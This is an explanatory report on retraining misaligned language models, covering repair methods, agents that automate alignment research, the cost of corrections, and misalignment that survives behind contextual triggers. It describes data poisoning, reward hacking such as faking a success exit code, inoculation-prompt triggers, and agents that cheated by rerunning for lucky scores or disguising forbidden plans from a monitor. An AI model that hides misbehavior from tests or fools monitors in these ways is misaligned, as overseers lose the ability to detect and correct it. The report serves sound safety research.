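Given good answers, the simplest objective is SFT, which both Epifano and Zhang and colleagues used. SFT makes the good answer more probable and takes no account of the bad one. Preference optimization uses both. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), works from a prompt x with a good answer y⁺ and a bad answer y⁻, and lowers

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x) ] ).

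Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. At the start, p/p₀ is 1 for both answers and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22 with β = 1. Another option is RL, which gave more durable repairs of GPT-OSS-20B than SFT did in the PEARL experiments.

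The best training method seems to vary with the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods for ten kinds of misbehavior. For power seeking, 95 percent of the methods used preference optimization. For jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization when it scored better.

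For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One such method, which an agent added to the study's shared notes, shows a frozen copy of the model a question without any pressure from the user. The model in training sees the same question with the pressure added and learns to match the copy's answer. This doesn't require a stronger model to supply the right answers, because the faulty model already gives them when the user doesn't pressure it. The method also keeps the corrected model similar to the original, which limits the damage to other abilities.

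Corrective examples alone tend to do such damage, so developers mix in ordinary ones. A3 has the faulty model answer a range of everyday prompts and adds those answers to the training data, so that the model practices its existing behavior while it learns the new one. The right proportion varies by model. Settings that suited Qwen2.5-7B cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 46 to 12 percent. A3 protected the Llama model by making 85 percent of the training data ordinary, but then reduced its sycophancy by only a little over 2 percentage points. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating post-training with safety examples added to the general data, instead of training the finished model further.

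### How quickly a misaligned model recovers

Cleaning the training data helps the next model, but a developer with a misaligned model already in use has to repair that one. Epifano also tested this kind of repair, taking the model organism that gave misaligned answers 28.5 percent of the time and training it for 107 more steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. Corrected versions of the bad medical answers reduced misalignment to 2.4 percent, and correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5 percent. Ordinary conversations reduced it to 14.9 percent, so almost any benign training helps, but good examples from the domain of the fault help much more.

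The repair left less misalignment than rewriting half the bad examples before training, which had left 14.1 percent. The order of training probably explains this. In the mixed data, the remaining bad examples counteracted the good ones until the last step, while the repair came afterward, with no bad examples to counteract it. By the same reasoning, later training might undo the repair, but Epifano didn't test this. The result therefore meets the definition of suppression, but it doesn't establish whether the misalignment was removed.

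Epifano lists other limits. The bad training changed only a very small adapter on one layer of the model, and a fault spread across all the weights might be harder to repair. Each condition had only three runs. The repaired models' medical answers still scored 10.5 and 12.8 points below the original model's 85.5 out of 100. The 56 questions included no prompts resembling the bad medical data, so they could not reveal conditional misalignment.

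An earlier experiment at OpenAI produced an even faster recovery. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, and then trained it on correct examples, four at a time. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned (a single ambiguous case). After 35 steps on correct health advice instead, which was unrelated to the original fault, 0.5 percent of its answers were misaligned.

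The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain does more to reverse the bad training, while training in another domain mainly suppresses the spread of misbehavior to other subjects. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 training steps.

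To explain such a fast recovery, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of separate features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training, identified the features whose activity had risen most, and tested each one by artificially strengthening or weakening it. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

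On this account, narrow bad training makes a model more likely to adopt a character that it learned in pretraining and that would give such advice, rather than teaching it many separate bad behaviors. The model takes on the rest of the character's conduct too. A few good examples would then be enough to make the model drop the character. This fits the speed of the recovery, but it also limits how far the result generalizes. Wang and colleagues say that light retraining works for this specific type of emergent misalignment and that their results don't imply the same for other misbehavior. A habit that a model acquired gradually, over a long run of RL with a faulty reward, may not depend on a single character that a few examples could remove.

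Rao and colleagues, whose good answers were at first much longer than their bad ones, have questioned whether the quick recovery is real. They claim that it largely disappears when the lengths are matched, but their results support a narrower conclusion. With matched lengths, the model still became aligned soon after the good training began, but the correction no longer appeared durable. That finding comes from one base model and eight test questions. Epifano's experiment makes it unlikely that length also explains the speed of recovery. The model recovered within 107 steps even though the rewritten answers and those in the ordinary conversations were both close in length to the bad ones.

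Rao and colleagues also looked for an abrupt turn in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, but found none that reliably coincided with it. Developers therefore can't yet rely on the weights to detect when a model has become misaligned or recovered. The result isn't evidence against the toxic persona feature, because Wang and colleagues measured the model's activity as it read and wrote, not changes in its weights.

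Most of these experiments give only a single misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar rates can differ greatly in which behaviors have changed, and that one behavior can shift a lot even when the rate is low. It proposes measuring eight behaviors separately, each against the model from before the bad training, and assessing capability apart from them. For a correction, this means testing the reported fault on its own as well as measuring the overall rate. The GPT-4o model that had become safe to talk to but still wrote insecure code is an example of why both are needed.

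### Agents that run the cycle

Each round of this cycle takes up researchers' time, and in August 2026 Chen and colleagues, working in an Anthropic fellowship program, reported how much of the work AI agents can take over. They chose ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, hallucination and cheating to satisfy a measure, and for each one an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of published methods and the results so far, wrote a proposal, and submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. Once the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model on a small fixed budget, received a score and started again.

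The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each of three to five benchmarks. If a model starts at 0.4 and training lifts it to 0.7, it has closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half, of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another gives 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5, and a benchmark with no improvement makes the overall score zero. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap in the final results, depending on the failure.

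Agents that optimize a benchmark may learn only how to pass it, so Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Some were demanding, such as the one for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in a document or web page it is processing. That benchmark had the model use software tools, which the visible ones did not. Others were more like the visible benchmarks, such as the one for power seeking, which used unseen games from the same collection. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

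The researchers also ran multi-turn audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested, and a judge scores the latter's worst behavior. The methods reduced the target behavior for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audits could have missed weaknesses that Claude models tend to overlook. As with Epifano's repair, nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive later training.

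For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods. All had at least a year's experience and a published paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's headline figures for deception are that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure averages several people's proposals. The agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

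Even that comparison favors the agents. The humans submitted an idea once and never saw how it did, while the agents could try again after every result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues accept both points and conclude more modestly that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas made no difference to their performance.

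The experiment closest to a commercial product used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct a stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method, and it had to improve all ten behaviors at once without making any of them much worse. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65 percent of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

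The scores are close, but the two models may not be equally safe. The 65 percent is the best result from more than 50 attempts, all scored on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. Anthropic's full training also has to address problems outside the ten categories, some too rare or too new to have a test.

After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents,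 and it relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic says it is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

### A correction in a released product

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 addressed harmful replies to people in mental distress, a fault that had appeared in use rather than one researchers had planted in the laboratory. On the company's own test, the share of compliant answers rose from 27 to 92 percent. This was a larger improvement than A3 achieved on an external sycophancy benchmark, and it came in a much more capable model.

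The evidence for OpenAI's correction is limited. OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the guidelines and supplied the grader, so none of the measurement was independent. The results also don't show how the model would respond to kinds of distress missing from the test set. The correction may not extend to them, since Anthropic's training on fictional dilemmas produced gains on targeted tests that did not carry over to broader audits.

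## What a correction costs in compute and time

Corrective training was short in the experiments described so far. Epifano repaired a model in 107 training steps, and OpenAI's researchers repaired GPT-4o in 35. But a developer also has to find the cause of the fault, test the corrected model and move users onto it, and users go on getting bad answers until then. Developers and researchers have published far more figures for training than for diagnosis, testing, rollout or the harm done to users in the meantime.

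### Diagnosis

Finding the cause of a fault may take months even when it needs little computing. OpenAI first measured the goblin habit in November 2025, when a check prompted by complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone showed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. The company wasn't alarmed. A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted the analysis that pointed to the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI retired in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement. A dangerous fault would have received attention sooner, though it might also have been rarer and harder to trace.

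### The bill for one failure

Chen and colleagues, who used automated researchers to search for corrections, report enough figures to estimate what the search cost. Each method trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a type of GPU (the chip that does most AI computing). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and the best method was chosen from about 150 that were scored. Running the Claude model behind an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a comparable chip, which is also plausible for the H200.

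| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 5 agents × 48 hours × $4 | $960 |
| Training | 150 methods × 0.5 GPU-hours × $1.50 to $3.00 | $113 to $225 |
| Total | | $1,073 to $1,185 |

Renting newer chips would raise the total. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a price of $14.208 an hour for a B200. At that rate, the 75 GPU-hours of training would cost $1,066 and the whole search about $2,030. By comparison, a human researcher who spent the full eight hours on one proposal cost $1,200. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, which cost about $128 in agent time.

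The total excludes the four other agents that surveyed published methods before the search began, the monitoring models that read each proposal's code, and the GPU time for testing every trained model. It also excludes the work of the people who chose the benchmarks and checked each one by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. It includes nothing for diagnosis, because the failures were already well known and had public tests, or for rollout, because the corrected models never had users.

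Larger models cost much more to correct. Chen and colleagues also had agents correct ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, 12 agents had eight H100 GPUs each for seven days, a total of 16,128 GPU-hours. Ten separate searches on the small models would have used 750. At $2 per H100-hour, the price in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the GPUs would cost about $32,000 per model. The agents would add about $8,000 if they cost the same $4 an hour. On a 10-point scale of bad behavior, the average fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B. The best version of the larger model appeared 80 hours before the end, so nearly half of the week's computing brought no further gain.

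### Commercial models and full post-training

Chen and colleagues report the time and data used to correct the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 but not the GPU-hours, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the cost. Claude Sonnet 5's attempts took about 60 hours in all. The best one used about 2,400 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 preference pairs for the open post-training recipe Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. This comparison makes the correction look more data-efficient than it was, because the two larger datasets helped turn a base model into an assistant, while the Claude checkpoint had already had some of that training.

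*Thomson* (2026) reports that a "value re-alignment stage" for a large model took about 210 B200 GPU-hours, compared with 87,842 for the training that followed. At $14.208 per GPU-hour, the stage would cost about $3,000.

Repeating all of post-training costs far more. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the final post-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at 7,128 GPU-hours for the ordinary version and 96,561 for the version that reasons at length before it answers. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $14,000 and $193,000. These figures exclude an SFT stage that the two versions shared.

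Most of the difference comes from RL, which requires the model to generate many answers. The reasoning model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87 percent of the energy used in its post-training. The GPUs that adjusted the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for those answers.

These figures are for running a finished recipe. Experiments and failed runs accounted for over 91 percent of the computing at every post-training stage, so developing such a recipe takes at least 11 times as much computing as running it once. A developer who repeats post-training to remove a fault already has a recipe, and would need computing only for one run and any experiments the changed part requires.

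Nobody outside the largest companies knows what a correction costs them. Morrison and colleagues describe post-training costs as almost entirely unreported, and outside estimates are too coarse to show them. Denain and Wu, of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs, a figure that combines pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training for GPT-5, and that it would have run short of time and of computing for experiments had it done the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says there is little data on how RL scales.

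### Testing, rollout and waiting

Testing can take nearly as much compute as training. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes a project to stop coding models from making things up when they fill a gap in a program. Its 35 completed training runs took roughly 640 H100-hours, and its 427 completed evaluations took roughly 500. Preparing the examples may have cost more than training and testing combined. It required about 2.5 million requests to other models, each with about 4,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. At the prices that *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* gives for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, these requests would cost about $22,500, roughly ten times the GPU bill at $2 an hour. The actual cost depends on which models the project used.

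Cheap tests are also imprecise. Chen and colleagues rejected a method for harming the model's abilities only if the model's new score was clearly worse, meaning that its 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the old one. For a model that passes a share p of n test prompts, that requires a drop of about

2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 200, the size of Chen and colleagues' instruction-following test, a drop has to exceed 12.7 percentage points to be detected. Their own estimate of the threshold is roughly 11 to 13 points. Detecting a 3-point drop in the same way would take about 3,600 prompts per model, 18 times as many.

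The developers of OLMo 3 reported spending about nine days on post-training with a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. For SFT, they trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours, then took about 12 hours to evaluate them, merge them and confirm the result. RL took about five days, including at least one lost to technical failures. A company with hundreds of millions of users may well test for longer. Anthropic tested its word limit for Claude Code for weeks without detecting the harm it caused.

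Rollout is quicker. OpenAI says it took about 24 hours to roll back its April 2025 personality update to GPT-4o, after changing the system prompt the night before. Retrained weights have to reach the same servers, so rolling them out after testing should take at least as long.

The harm to users grows with every day of delay. Suppose a service answers a billion messages a day and a fault spoils one answer in 10,000. That makes 100,000 bad answers a day, or a million if retraining takes ten days. If the developer also changes the system prompt after the first day and prevents half of the later bad answers, the total falls to 550,000. Real delays can be longer. The update that improved GPT-5's replies to people in distress came about two months after the August 2025 version.

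| Cost | New system prompt | Rollback | Further training | Repeated post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Know the symptom | Find a version without the fault | Collect failing cases | Find the source in the recipe |
| Training | None | None | 75 GPU-hours for 150 attempts on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters; 16,128 for a week's search on larger ones | 7,128 to 96,561 GPU-hours for one final run of OLMo 3 32B |
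| Testing | Weeks for the Claude Code word limit | Mostly done before the old version's release | 548 audit conversations per attempt on the two larger open models | About 12 hours after SFT alone for OLMo 3 |
| Rollout | One night for GPT-4o | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | At least as long as a rollback | At least as long as a rollback |
| Harm while users wait | Ends soonest, but only where the prompt applies | Ends within days, at the price of the update's improvements | Continues through training and testing | Continues longest |

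### Should retraining come first?

Training a correction takes little compute and time, so a developer could reasonably try it first whenever a fault appears, if training is the main cost, results from small models carry over to large ones, and one round of training is enough.

Training comes closest to being the main cost of a correction when the fault is familiar. Sycophancy, for example, has public benchmarks and well-known remedies, so a developer can skip most of the diagnosis and reuse existing tests. Yet in the bill for one failure, training GPUs made up less than a fifth of the total at ordinary prices, even though the bill left out diagnosis and rollout. The price of GPUs also leaves out the four months that the goblin habit went unexplained, and the harm that a more serious fault would have done in that time. As training gets cheaper, its price becomes a worse guide to the cost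 of the whole correction.

There is fairly strong evidence that methods developed on small models also work on larger ones. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on larger models, and OLMo 3's developers worked out their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Settings transfer less well. The OLMo team still had to try four learning rates (the size of each training step) on the larger model, and the settings that Zhang and colleagues used on a Qwen model badly damaged a Llama model of nearly the same size. The remedy they recommend is to repeat post-training, which would take thousands of GPU-hours for a model like OLMo 3 32B. Faults in the most capable models may also take more compute and time to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some may appear only over days of autonomous work, so a developer would need many long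 runs to see them reliably.

Early attempts bring most of the gain, which favors a single round. The agents reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of a search. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from across the ranking on a 10-point scale of bad behavior. The untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5, and the top-ranked method 2.1. But a developer who trains once can't know where in the ranking the attempt will fall. For deception, the lowest-ranked method audited left the model at 8.1, worse than its 7.5 without training. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 rounds of tuning for each fault.

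A small compute budget also limits which training methods can be used. The agents rarely used RL because each method had one GPU for only about half an hour, even though RL repaired GPT-OSS-20B more durably. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an example of ordinary post-training, the main RL stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, while continued pretraining, SFT and preference optimization together took 327. A developer who chooses a method that uses less compute may have to repeat the correction if the fault returns.

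When retraining takes little compute and time, a developer has good reason to start early, but that doesn't justify leaving users with the fault until it finishes. The developer can change the system prompt or roll back to an earlier version on the day it confirms a serious fault, and begin retraining the same day. The correction for a harmless habit like the goblins can wait for the next regular round of post-training. Retraining has to come first when every earlier version has the fault and outside companies run the model with their own prompts, because then neither quick repair is available.

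## Misalignment that survives behind a contextual trigger

After retraining a model, a developer reruns the tests that the old version failed. If the new version passes, it is natural to conclude that the fault is gone. That conclusion has three premises:

1. The old model failed the tests because of the fault.
2. The retrained model passes the same tests.
3. If the retrained model still had the fault, it would still fail them.

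After retraining a model to remove a fault, a developer usually assumes that if the fault remained, the same prompts would still bring it out. This can be false, because retraining may change which prompts do so. Suppose a chatbot gives reckless advice about everything, and its developer retrains it on sensible answers to ordinary questions. If the chatbot is still reckless whenever a user asks for the answer as a table, a test made up of ordinary questions won't show it.

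This is conditional misalignment. The cue that brings out the misbehavior is called the trigger, and it usually resembles something in the faulty training data. The model need not be hiding anything on purpose, and deliberate hiding is a separate problem.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterward, and telling the model during training that the bad behavior is wanted. All three produced models that did well on the standard questions but behaved worse when the prompt resembled the bad examples.

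One hypothesis is that bad examples change a model in two ways. They make it more likely to misbehave in general, and they link misbehavior to particular features of the data, such as code templates. An earlier study of GPT-4o trained on insecure code is consistent with this. The model gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of ordinary questions, and to 65 percent when the prompts evoked programming. A fix could remove the general tendency but leave the link to code in place. The hypothesis is based on the models' answers, not on an examination of their weights.

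### Mixing bad examples with good ones

Training data for a commercial model comes from many sources, so any bad examples are likely to be a small share of it. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues generated 3,000 safe recipes for dishes without fish or seafood and 3,000 fish and seafood recipes that each included a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisoned. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, and versions of them that mentioned fish or the sea.

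With 20 percent poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, so that test didn't reveal the misalignment either. The misalignment was less well hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10 percent poisoned recipes.

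The bad data in the second mixture was insecure code, and the good data was ordinary chat, with questions from a public dataset and answers by GPT-4.1. For the trigger, Dubiński and colleagues used a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside a program. The eight questions still had nothing to do with programming.

When a fifth of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time without the coding prompt and 22.3 percent of the time with it. With 90 percent insecure code, the rate with the coding prompt was only slightly higher, at 25.0 percent. The good data had therefore almost eliminated the misbehavior on ordinary prompts but barely reduced it on prompts that resembled the bad data. Models trained on as little as 5 percent insecure code still misbehaved when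 given the coding prompt.

On a few questions, the rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further, a pattern the averages hid. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at some of these mixtures to check that this was not noise. A developer therefore can't assume that less bad data will cause less misalignment on every kind of question.

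The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, and with bad security advice instead of insecure code. In that case the trigger was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, which many real users might make.

### Training on good examples afterward

One experiment closely matches how a developer repairs a released model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code until they were broadly misaligned, then trained copies of the misaligned models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary chat. Misaligned answers became rarer as the number of examples grew. The table shows the result for 10,000 examples next to the results for mixed data. The paper gives the rates for 100 and 1,000 examples only in a chart.

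| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code mixed with chat | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code mixed with chat | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | About 0.1% | 0.41% |

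The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the coding prompt, so the repair did not fully restore the original behavior. But the remaining rate of 0.41 percent is small. It is about ten of the 2,400 answers that three models gave to eight questions, each asked 100 times per model, and all ten came from two of the questions. The paper gives slightly different figures for the rate on ordinary prompts, from zero to 0.1 percent, so the exact ratio between the two rates is unreliable.

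The gap reappeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 chat examples, and with a different set of chat data, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Training on good examples afterward removed far more of the triggered misbehavior than mixing them in did. The order of training probably explains the difference, as in Epifano's experiments. Dubiński and colleagues also made the repair harder than necessary by using general conversation instead of examples of secure code. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that secure code might have left less of the misbehavior.

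### Safety training that missed agentic tasks

Much more misalignment remained in a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), studied models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on the company's own programming tasks. For example, a program could exit with a code that signals success before any test had checked its output. Developers call this reward hacking because the model earns the reward without doing the work. These models also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

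MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, using RL from human feedback on chat-like prompts. By Dubiński and colleagues' account, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. On some tests where the model worked as an agent, including realistic sessions with Claude Code, up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained.

The misbehavior returned in an entire type of work, though nobody had planted a trigger. A trigger this broad is easier to find than a Python string, but it also comes up far more often in use. The misbehavior survived outside the chat that the safety training covered, much like the blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues studied.

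It is less clear how often cheating in RL leads to broad misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and open training software in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models reliably learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. One version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 2.5 percent of the time on the standard open-ended questions, but 65 percent of the time in a test that gave it a chance to frame a colleague. A developer who used only the open-ended questions would have seen little wrong with this model even before trying to repair it.

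### Telling the model that the bad behavior is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a fault from spreading while the model learns from bad examples. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the bad behavior, such as a statement that cheating on the tests is fine, and leaves it out when people use the model.

The loss used in supervised fine-tuning suggests one reason this might work. Suppose a model would give a certain insecure answer with probability 0.01 normally and 0.6 if told to write insecure code. The loss on that answer is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, without the instruction, and −log 0.6, or about 0.5, with it. Because the instruction already makes the answer likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. But training also reinforces the bad behavior under that instruction, and none of the examples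 show the model how to behave when the instruction is missing.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But the study's evaluations left out the instruction used in training, so the figure doesn't cover how the models behave when the most obvious trigger is present.

To test for triggers, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. The models behaved well without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code gave misaligned answers under the harmless prompts, so those prompts alone don't explain the misalignment.

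In another experiment, the researchers used a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question came with a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of answers to these questions. After inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1 percent of the time. When the researchers put that prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. A prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt left much narrower triggers, so the effect of the wording is hard to predict.

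Dubiński and colleagues then looked for features of Anthropic's training that might explain its better result. RL trains a model on its own answers, while their experiments had mostly used answers the model had not written. They therefore trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they restored the prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Anthropic's models also reasoned before answering, and adding such reasoning to DeepSeek's training data cut its rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Cheating on tests may also be less closely associated with villainy in pretraining data than Nazism is, so the inoculation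 would have less to undo.

Other researchers have found misalignment behind a trigger in smaller models too. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five kinds of harmful advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the malicious-assistant prompt. Some of the misaligned answers under that prompt may be obedience, since it asks for malice.

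Two modifications to inoculation reduce the unwanted behavior that remains. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, set aside the 5 percent of training examples that showed only good behavior and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They paired these examples with a variety of harmless prompts and inoculated only the rest. This trains the model to behave well under prompts that don't ask for the bad behavior. In all six experiments, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted behavior appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation. It still appeared when a prompt asked for it, and the method worked considerably less well when bad examples were mistaken for clean ones.

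A developer that knows the trigger can also train against it directly. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, collected the answers that inoculated models gave without the inoculation prompt, then trained the models to give the same answers with the prompt restored. Chen and colleagues' agents used a similar method against sycophancy. Triggered misalignment fell to nearly zero in three open models, and rewordings of the trigger also became less effective. However, the test used only five answers to each of eight questions, and a model that misbehaved 2 percent of the time would give 40 answers without misbehaving about 45 percent of the time.

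### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 carries the trigger, and the model gives a misaligned answer to 22 percent of those prompts and to none of the others. The 22 percent is the rate for GPT-4o trained on the mixture with a fifth insecure code, not for the model repaired with 10,000 chat examples. The overall rate is

0.001 × 0.22 = 0.00022, or 0.022 percent.

If 0.022 percent of ordinary prompts produce a misaligned answer, a tester who draws n prompts at random has a 1 − (1 − 0.00022)ⁿ probability of seeing at least one failure. For 800 prompts, that is about 16 percent, so the model would pass the test about five times out of six. The tester would need about 13,600 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. At the same rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day would give about 220,000 misaligned answers daily.

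Dubiński and colleagues also collected 800 answers per model, but they asked eight fixed questions 100 times each. None of those questions contained the trigger, so in this example, repeating them any number of times would never reveal the fault.

The misalignment left in the repaired model is even harder to find by random sampling. The model gives misaligned responses to 0.41 percent of triggered prompts, so the trigger causes about four misaligned responses per million prompts overall, and the tester would need about 730,000 random prompts for the same 95 percent chance of seeing one. If every test prompt carried the trigger, about 730 would be enough for the repaired model and about a dozen for the mixed model.

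Drawing more prompts from real use only partly solves the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how a new model will behave by having it continue the beginnings of real conversations. If each conversation is independent, a simulation of a million conversations has a little under a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

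### How much the residue matters

Even an imperfect repair prevents most of the harm. Before the repair, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of ordinary questions. After retraining on 10,000 chat examples, it did so about 0.1 percent of the time. If one prompt in 1,000 carried the coding trigger, the overall rate would still be about 0.1 percent, and most of the remaining misaligned answers would come from ordinary prompts. Dubiński and colleagues agree that the remedies may be worth using, as long as developers know what the limits are.

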